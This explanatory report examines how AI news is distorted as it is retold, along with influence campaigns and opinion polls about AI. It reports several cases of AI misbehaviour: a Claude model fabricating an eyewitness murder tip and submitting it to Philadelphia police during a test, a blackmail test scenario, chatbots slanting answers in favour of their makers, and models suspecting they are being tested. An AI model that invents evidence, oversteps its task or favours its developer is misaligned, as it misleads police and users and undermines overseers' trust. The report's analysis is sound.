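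Four days later, the Substack writer Josh of Arc (2026) wrongly told readers in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* that the problem "had not been fully solved" and that the model's solution applied only under limited conditions. This mistake is more interesting because it sounds like a sensible correction of online hype.

The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. In A and B, the fluid always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. In C and D, the fluid can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C and D. The force looks like a special condition to anyone who doesn't know it is part of the problem, and even specialists seem to have neglected it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported the result as the second solution of a Millennium problem and, in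 its account of Buckmaster's statement, called forcing the "often-ignored" piece.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced breakdowns of this kind, but their forces were not smooth enough to meet the official conditions. Both AI-assisted teams built on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

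The Millennium problem is therefore solved. Josh of Arc could fairly have pointed out that OpenAI's proof doesn't establish whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, so the fact that it hasn't been paid is no sign that mathematicians doubt the proof.

A dispute over credit also changed as it was retold. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied seeing any of the work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Josh of Arc retold this as "the discovery" that OpenAI may have poached the research.

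### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The blackmail test involved an invented person, but some reporters wrote as if it had involved real users. In July 2026, a message from another Anthropic test reached a real police department. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. On 18 July, Claude submitted a message claiming to recall someone near the scene "matching the description", although the page did not describe the killer.

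Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later. The police confirmed the 7 October date to CBS News for *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police.

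People dispute how serious this incident was, but not whether it happened. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found, including this one, had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

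Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. The tip had gone to spam and no investigator received it, so it did little harm. But Anthropic can't take credit for the tip being marked as spam, and it didn't find out for ten weeks that its model had sent false information to the police. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

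Reporters could make the incident sound grave or trivial without getting a fact wrong. On the evening of 9 October, Fox Business published *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026). An hour later, the local station Fox 29 published *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). Neither headline mentions a test. Someone who saw only the first might picture Claude inventing evidence for a customer, while the second makes the tip sound like ordinary junk mail.

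Novaknown's headline suggests that Claude disobeyed an instruction not to submit anything destructive by filing a fake murder tip. Anthropic had given that instruction, and had also told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company wrote in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. That gap was Anthropic's mistake, and the headline hides it, although one can argue that a false murder tip is destructive and that Claude should have known better.

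Websites also omitted facts as they summarised one another. On 10 October, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that nobody knew which model was involved or what the tip claimed, and called on Anthropic and the police to release this information. Anthropic had published both details the day before. Mitchell cited a local television station and three technology sites but not the company's report, and so gave readers the impression that Anthropic was hiding information it had already published.

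### Recurring changes

When people retell a test result, they usually leave out the test conditions first. Headlines describe somebody doing something, so "Claude blackmailed users" works better as a headline than a sentence about an invented scenario. Yet the conditions determine what the result is evidence for. A scenario built to put pressure on a model can show that the model is capable of blackmail, but it provides very little evidence about how often this would happen to a customer. People who see only a screenshot can't tell which of these the test showed.

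People tend to retell a possibility as something that happened when it comes with a vivid story. Hamilton's drone scenario had an operator, a target and a motive, so it was easy to retell as a real event. A general statement that AI weapons may behave unpredictably would have been harder to misreport, but probably few people would have repeated it.

The way employees write can lead readers to mistake their personal views for their employer's. In his reply to Coxon's thread, Evan Hubinger used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally think" when estimating the odds. People who attach his estimate to the "we" attribute to Anthropic a forecast it never issued.

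People often dismiss a disclosure by calling it marketing. Coxon expected this and wrote in his thread that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". The conservative outlet Blaze Media gave Anthropic credit for publishing embarrassing results about its AI, but repeated the suggestion that its response might be little more than advertising for the company's favourite virtues. The suspicion is understandable, but a company can also profit from publicising something that really happened.

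A better check is whether anyone outside the company can confirm the claim. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their own records, researchers elsewhere reproduced the blackmail behaviour, and anyone with the right software can run OpenAI's Lean proof. The drone story had no such confirmation and was the only one of the four to be discredited.

A wrong correction can also sound more responsible than the truth. People who had learned to distrust hype about AI had good reason to believe that Navier–Stokes was only partly solved. Volunteers rating a Community Note on the subject would have needed to know how outside forces are treated in the official problem.

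### Chatbots that explain disputes about their makers

Many people now check claims by asking a chatbot. If the claim is about an AI company, the chatbot may be that company's product. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots go easier on their own makers. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment.

Researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from The New York Times and links popular on the technology forum Hacker News. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. The 25 prompts resembled questions a user might ask, such as whether an article is correct or how it reflects on the company and its chief executive. Other AI models, which weren't told where an answer came from, gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for how favourable its language, content and completeness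 were to the company.

A simple average would be misleading, because some models are more favourable to every company and some companies have worse scandals. Suppose scores run from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable), and Grok, made by xAI, averages 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies. Suppose the other companies' models average 0.40 and 0.45 on the same stories. Grok's average is then 0.10 higher for xAI stories than for the rest, while the other models' average is 0.05 lower. Finke and Casper call the gap between these two differences, here 0.15, partiality. Their statistical model also adjusts for the prompt and for the model doing the scoring.

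The numbers in that example are invented, but the result is close to the real one for xAI.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

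On the original five-point scale, the bias is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the first four results. The researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one.

Finke and Casper picked the following examples because they were unusually favourable to the model's developer. After reading that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, Grok 4.3 advised the user not to change how they dealt with xAI. DeepSeek's newest model, asked whether an accusation by OpenAI justified more regulation of DeepSeek, replied that regulation should follow evidence, "not competitive panic". Extreme answers like these are easier to picture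 than the averages, but a typical answer is only slightly slanted, and a user who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

Nobody knows why four companies' models do this and three don't. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by using documents its own staff wrote. Finke and Casper also consider the possibility that a model develops the tendency by itself. They point to a passage in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, where the company asks Claude to be cautious about causing it reputational harm. The passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, so it's suggestive at most.

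The study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were accurate. If a viral accusation against xAI is exaggerated, an answer that plays it down may be the most accurate one. The models may also have behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial. That could be real progress, a result of newer models being better at detecting tests, or a coincidence. The companies have since released newer models. The collection also included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

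In at least 23 answers about news that broke after their training data ended, two Claude models expressed suspicion that they were being tested. One answer raised the possibility that the user was checking whether the model would "credulously accept fabricated documents" that made Anthropic look bad. A claim that went viral this morning is always newer than the training data, so Claude could treat a true report about Anthropic, such as the one about the false murder tip, as a probable fake, even when the user has supplied the article. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company for politically sensitive work, or none at all.

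## Evidence of paid and coordinated campaigns

Some of what people see about AI on social media is paid for. Groups that fear AI and groups that fear regulation both sponsor videos, pay creators, buy advertisements and finance political committees. Some also hand out talking points, and someone has run hundreds of fake accounts.

A campaign can be paid and still be open about its funding. When a science video in a coordinated campaign names its sponsor, viewers know who paid and can discount the message. If a post is marked "ad" but doesn't name the advertiser, viewers know that someone paid but not who, and if a paid post has no label, they know neither. Many similar posts appearing at once do not prove coordination, because a thousand people who post the same complaint on the same morning may only have read the same news story.

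American law also allows different degrees of secrecy. A super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) non-profit, named after a section of the tax code, can campaign on issues without disclosing its donors.

### Paying creators to warn about AI

ControlAI, a British AI safety non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid for on another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular series SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

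That ratio mostly reflects SciShow's existing audience, many of whom would have watched whatever the series put out that week. Hank Green, whose series it is, told the paper, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", and added that viewers should hear a variety of opinions.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effects on society. Posts about automation at work counted as well as posts about catastrophe, so the rule did not require fellows to express a particular opinion. However, they also heard safety advocates explain how to talk to strangers about extinction. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offered twenty people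 paid, full-time places for three months.

The groups disclosed all of this funding to a reporter or on their own websites, but that doesn't mean every video is labeled. Some creators who have worked with the movement post mostly about other topics, and a casual viewer could easily miss the connection.

Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

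Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to calculate what this kind of attention costs. Chen works with Manifund, which funds AI safety videos and was considering funding more, so the estimate comes from an interested party. It uses this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three terms are matters of judgement. "Audience" is 1 for average people and higher for influential ones. "Fidelity" is how well a video conveys something important, relative to the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear.

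Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote a video buys about 8 unadjusted minutes. Much of the gap comes from the adjustment, which multiplies viewing minutes by three weights. They estimated that Miles' channel had cost $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 per dollar. They gave Miles' audience a weight of 12, which raises the result to about 380 if the other two weights are 1.

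| Way of buying attention | Unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Robert Miles' channel | 32 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Promoting a video on YouTube | 8 |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

Four times as much viewing per dollar as advertising would still be good value if the estimates were right, but some were wrong. One creator replied that the score for their short videos should be 389 instead of 18, because the list had greatly undercounted the viewing time and listed the grant at three times its actual size. The creator also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole channel, and that some podcasts on the list had bought views through advertising. Mox nevertheless promoted its fellowship with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called "two hours of attention".

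### Political money

Political groups have far more to spend. The largest network belongs to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports rapid development and lighter regulation. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) lists several of its donors. Public First Action, which wants stronger oversight, has disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. The sums below come from *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026), *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) and *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* (Transformer).

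| Group | Known funders | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Joe Lonsdale of 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, Perplexity | Over $140 million raised, by its own account |
| Build American AI, its non-profit arm | Need not disclose | $50 million in reserves, by its own account |
| Innovation Council Action | Need not disclose | $100 million promised |
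| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic |

Axios lists OpenAI's president, Brockman, rather than the company as a donor to Leading the Future, which critics often call OpenAI's super PAC. People at two competing AI companies have still funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation, so each side can accuse the other of serving a business.

The announced totals are hard to check. Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The sum, $75.1 million, matches the total on a tracker run by Citation Needed, but the network had announced almost twice as much by April. Pledges or gifts to Build American AI may account for the difference.

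Much of the money also goes on messages that have little to do with AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission, an affiliate of Leading the Future, ran an advertisement calling the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement mentioned technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. By June, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on the primaries and Public First more than $13 million, according to Transformer, but a super PAC's spending is a poor guide to how much AI messaging people see.

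It can also be hard to see who receives the money. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had filed a complaint with the FEC. It alleged that American Mission and its sister committee Think Big had routed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

Innovation Council Action, run by the former White House official Taylor Budowich, announced in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had taken down web pages describing worries about jobs, energy use and safety as "hoaxes". Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer found no election spending by the group and no advertisements on Meta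 or Google. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports about the group's spending were accurate.

The missing records are weaker evidence than they look, because a group of this type doesn't have to report its total spending until it files an annual tax return, and payments to influencers wouldn't appear in the places Transformer checked.

### Payments to influencers

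In spring 2026, the marketing agency SM4 offered creators $5,000 for each TikTok video promoting Build American AI's message that the United States must beat China. In a sample script, the creator worries about China taking "personal data from me and my kids" and finishes with "I'm Team USA!!!" The agency's invitees included Taylor Lorenz, who reported the offer in WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long extracts from her article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

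Two influencers who post about family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, published videos in favour of American AI. Both labelled the videos as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Neither answered WIRED's questions. At SM4's price, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would pay for 20 videos, and the reserves that Build American AI says it has would pay for 10,000.

A larger and less open operation seems to have worked through Urban Legend, a marketing firm with many right-wing influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog working to ensure that AI benefits everybody, "not just the companies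 developing it". It has more reason to look for hidden funding of the industry's defenders than of its critics, so its evidence deserves scrutiny.

There is good evidence that a firm ran paid campaigns to promote articles about AI. The links in the posts went through a tracking address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. The firm's 2023 terms promised creators fees for "Conversions", such as clicks. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts with these links, mostly about other subjects, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most posts didn't mention payment. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI, while many of the rest attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported selling chips to China.

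Someone posting independently would have little reason to use a link containing a payment code, but the code identifies only the firm, not the customer. One post named Build American AI as the advertiser, which is fairly direct evidence of who the customer was. Other campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, but anybody who liked those articles could have paid to promote them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

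### Telling a campaign from agreement

A contract or a payment record would settle most arguments about whether a campaign was coordinated. Lorenz had evidence that was nearly as strong, an offer from the agency itself. Investigators without such documents must rely on the wording and timing of posts and on signs that one operator controls several accounts.

Shared wording is easy to find, but its value as evidence of a coordinated campaign is easy to overestimate. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, wrote that the similarities "hint at" a coordinated effort. They support little more than that, because people also copy slogans they agree with without being paid. A long, odd sentence or a repeated factual mistake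 is harder to explain that way, though it may still come from talking points that people used willingly and without pay.

Suspicious timing is weak evidence of coordination without a baseline from similar accounts. Suppose 12 of 40 suspected accounts attack a bill within the same three hours. If only 8 of 400 similar accounts (2%) did so, an investigator would expect fewer than one of the 40 to join in by coincidence, so 12 would be remarkable. But if 120 of the 400 (30%) did so, the investigator should expect about 12, and the most likely explanation is that the bill was in the news.

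Common control of accounts is much stronger evidence. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary people, including day traders and a nurse's aide. Since November 2025, they had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, supporting Nvidia, attacking Anthropic's views on safety and dismissing calls to slow AI down. After a damaging news story about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, six of them made the same defence in nearly the same words. The network also backed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war, which would be an unusual interest for ordinary people who post about chip exports.

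Model Republic traces the accounts to an Israeli influence business that claims to have closed, but this link doesn't show who hired the business. Nvidia said that it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them. The customer could also be an investor or a chip reseller with the same interests as Nvidia.

Some campaigns can be identified from their software. In April, a "reporter" for the news site Acutus, called Michael Chen, emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asking for written answers about a Tennessee AI bill. Searches found nobody of that name publicly connected with the site. According to *The Influence Machine*, the site's code contained a "Generate Story Draft" button and an "AI interviewer" that sent emails under false names. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found links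 between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. The code is good evidence that machines did the reporting. The evidence that Leading the Future paid for it is indirect, because it depends on the super PAC's consultants, who may have other clients. In its headline, Model Republic says only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site.

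### The backlash against AI safety groups

Soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread in September 2026, many accounts on X began attacking the people and organisations that warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) asked whether the attacks were sincere or organised. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

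Every line of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned. Johnston concludes that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz.

Johnston chose the accounts because they had made the attacks, so the method can't support all of that. The sample doesn't show what share of all critics have industry ties. For example, 5,000 people might criticise AI safety groups in a month, and 50 of them, or 1%, might work for the industry. If those 50 post constantly, a search for the busiest critics might return 60 accounts, 40 of them from the industry. Two-thirds of the list would then have industry ties, compared with 1% of all critics. Johnston's claim is closer to saying that industry accounts supplied most of the reach. That could still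 be true if the 40 also had the largest followings, but showing it would require view counts for their posts and everyone else's.

Johnston also gives no comparison for the rise in attacks after the thread. A thread that spreads so widely will increase almost every kind of talk about AI safety. If attacks went from 50 a day to 500 while praise went from 100 to 1,000, attacks would still be a third of the total. Johnston could have made a stronger case by counting posts that defended safety groups over the same days, or by checking whether accounts with industry ties reacted faster than other conservative accounts.

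Ties to an organisation don't prove that it gave instructions. Someone who invests in AI companies probably opposed regulation long before September, and is likely to say so when senators demand it. Johnston suggests that Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, which called for outside evaluators, prompted the attacks on METR. That is quite plausible, and it would explain why many people attacked the same obscure organisation in the same week without anyone telling them to.

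Johnston's article also names frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left who think fear of AI is industry hype. It acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI. The evidence shows that industry insiders and political operatives joined the backlash in large numbers, but not that they started it or that one organisation directed it.

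Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Official accounts are coordinated almost by definition, but these accounts posted openly under their own names.

The other side makes the same accusation. David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. He co-hosts the All-In podcast, which Johnston lists among the sources of the backlash. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacks Humans First, a group trying to build a popular movement for AI safety, as a creation of effective altruists in disguise. It complains that the founders didn't announce the group's origins when they set it up.

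Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms part of the story: Humans First recruited a conservative activist this year to reach conservatives, and she became its chair in April. Hiring a messenger the audience trusts is ordinary politics, and Build American AI did much the same when it looked for left-leaning mothers. A group should say where it came from, but calling its support fake requires evidence that the supporters are invented or paid, and the founders' connections don't show that.

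### The same charge against Coxon

Some critics said that Coxon's thread was a funded campaign. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* treats it as suspicious that calls for AI laws appeared within minutes of the thread. The post is from a software company's blog and gets Coxon's surname wrong, so it is better evidence that the accusation was circulating than that it was true. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no fake campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image".

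The AI industry has plenty of money and remains unpopular, which suggests that popularity is hard to buy. This doesn't rule out a planned start to a controversy, which *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a post on the marketing trade blog ContentGrip, calls a "hybrid launch".

People who follow AI policy for a living may quote any prominent resignation within 15 minutes, so the early quotes from AI policy accounts should be compared with a baseline, which would be fairly easy to get. If the same accounts took hours to notice Jan Leike's and Mrinank Sharma's departures, their speed in September would suggest advance notice. It wouldn't establish payment, and messages between Coxon and the groups would be far better evidence than timing.

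### Foreign influence operations

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably operated from China. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese. One group asked for comments and cartoons about data centres raising electricity bills, in the voices of ordinary Americans. Accounts that looked fake then posted these on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

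The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and one of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated posters. OpenAI connected the group to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had exposed their ChatGPT data. Accounts from the group and accounts making the false claim had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours, and every account that quoted it was new and had few or no followers.

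Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the false claims, so it had some reason to make the threat look large, which makes its admission that the campaigns failed more believable.

X announced in late August that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which around 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy. TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's example images had also appeared in OpenAI's report. The two companies may therefore have found parts of the same network, and counting their findings as two campaigns could exaggerate the effort.

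In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta points out that X didn't say how much engagement the 200 accounts got or what the other accounts were doing. DiResta studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory and has an interest in defending that work, but her point is a good one. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity found that it had essentially no audience. Such networks commonly get little engagement. In six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter exposed before the 2022 midterm elections, 592,333 of 705,864 tweets (84%) got no likes.

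The operations may have had more effect by giving people an argument against real opponents of data centres. AI industry groups were already blaming China for the opposition in June, although Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that they couldn't say how many posts came from China or its proxies. One of their examples was a South Asian account complaining about billionaires, but someone in South Asia could hold that opinion without any direction from China. The operations' two hundred accounts had no audience, so they can't explain why 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in an August survey cited by Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

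China's state media can also join the debate openly. In June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold WIRED's investigation of Build American AI and presented it as evidence that Americans were exaggerating the threat from Chinese AI.

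## Surveys of opinion before and after viral warnings

Pollsters try to measure whether viral warnings about AI change people's minds, which view counts and campaign budgets don't show. A warning could change survey answers in three ways. People might come to believe that AI is more dangerous, rank the issue higher among their concerns (greater salience), or start to support a policy they used to oppose, such as a pause in development. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

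### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

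About 2% of voters expected AI to end humanity and also put it among their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% figures approximate, but in this poll, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

The question allows only two answers, so someone struggling with rent and medical bills may name the cost of living and healthcare and still worry about AI. "Don't care" is therefore too strong a description of these voters. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly, as it did after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. This explanation is plausible but rests on an analogy with abortion.

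Support for regulation was already high at the time. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. Because few people remained to be persuaded, support had far less room to rise than the issue's salience.

### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction in very different words. The table below compares five polls. YouGov ran the oldest for Yahoo News, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives its results. The two polls taken after Coxon's thread are Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Politico poll, which Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) summarises.

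| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
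| Politico, September 2026, over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026, adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

A respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity could tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, Politico that the chance is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. A reporter who compared The Argument's 27% with Politico's two-thirds could then report that fear had more than doubled over the summer, even though this respondent's view had not changed. The three polls from before the thread already differ by 26 points.

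Questions about concern are also ambiguous. Some people take "how concerned are you" to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think the outcome is. Others take it to mean how bad the outcome would be, and nearly everybody thinks extinction would be bad. The answers can be hard to reconcile too. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% of respondents to a February and March 2026 survey were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so the figure for AI should be no higher, but it was 45% a few weeks later. Sampling error could account for the gap.

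Comparing polls with mismatched questions can also make a warning seem to have reassured people. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). In September, after Coxon's thread, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a figure of 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The seven-point difference does not show that the thread reassured people, because the two polls had different pollsters, samples and answer options.

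Polls taken before and after a viral warning can be safely compared only if the same pollster asked the same question both times. Any bias from the question's wording, or from who answers that pollster's surveys, should then affect both results about equally.

### The margin of error on a change

Even identical questions give slightly different results each time, because each poll reaches different people. For a result near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

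Margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of respondents)

With 1,600 respondents, a common size for a national poll, that comes to about 2.4 points. The Economist/YouGov poll of late May 2026, for example, had 1,604 respondents, according to *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026).

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both results could be off. The margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so two polls with margins of 2.4 points each give a margin of about 3.4 points.

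Weighting increases the margin of error further. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, so the result depends more on fewer people. In the notes to a poll of 2,064 adults from 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) gives a formula that multiplies the margin by √(1 + CV²), where CV measures how much the weights vary. CV was about 0.8 in that poll, which gives a factor of about 1.28. Applying the same factor to the two polls of 1,600 raises the margin on the difference between them from 3.5 points to about 4.4.

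A viral post could have a real effect that is much too small for typical before-and-after polls to detect. If a fifth of adults heard about a warning and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, opinion would move by 2 points. A pollster would need almost 8,000 people in each poll to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 2 points. Polls can therefore show "no significant change" even if a warning persuaded several million people.

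### Polls with the same question before and after

Few pollsters happened to ask the same question about AI both before and after 8 September, the day of Coxon's thread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, provides one pair of results. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports several more from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

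| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults) | 53% (published 30 September) | −2 |
| Navigator: AI is a policy priority for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 16% (published 17 September) | +9 |
| Navigator: unfavourable view of AI | 41% (December 2025) | 51% (published 17 September) | +10 |
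| Navigator: would oppose a data centre in the local community | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (published 17 September) | +26 |

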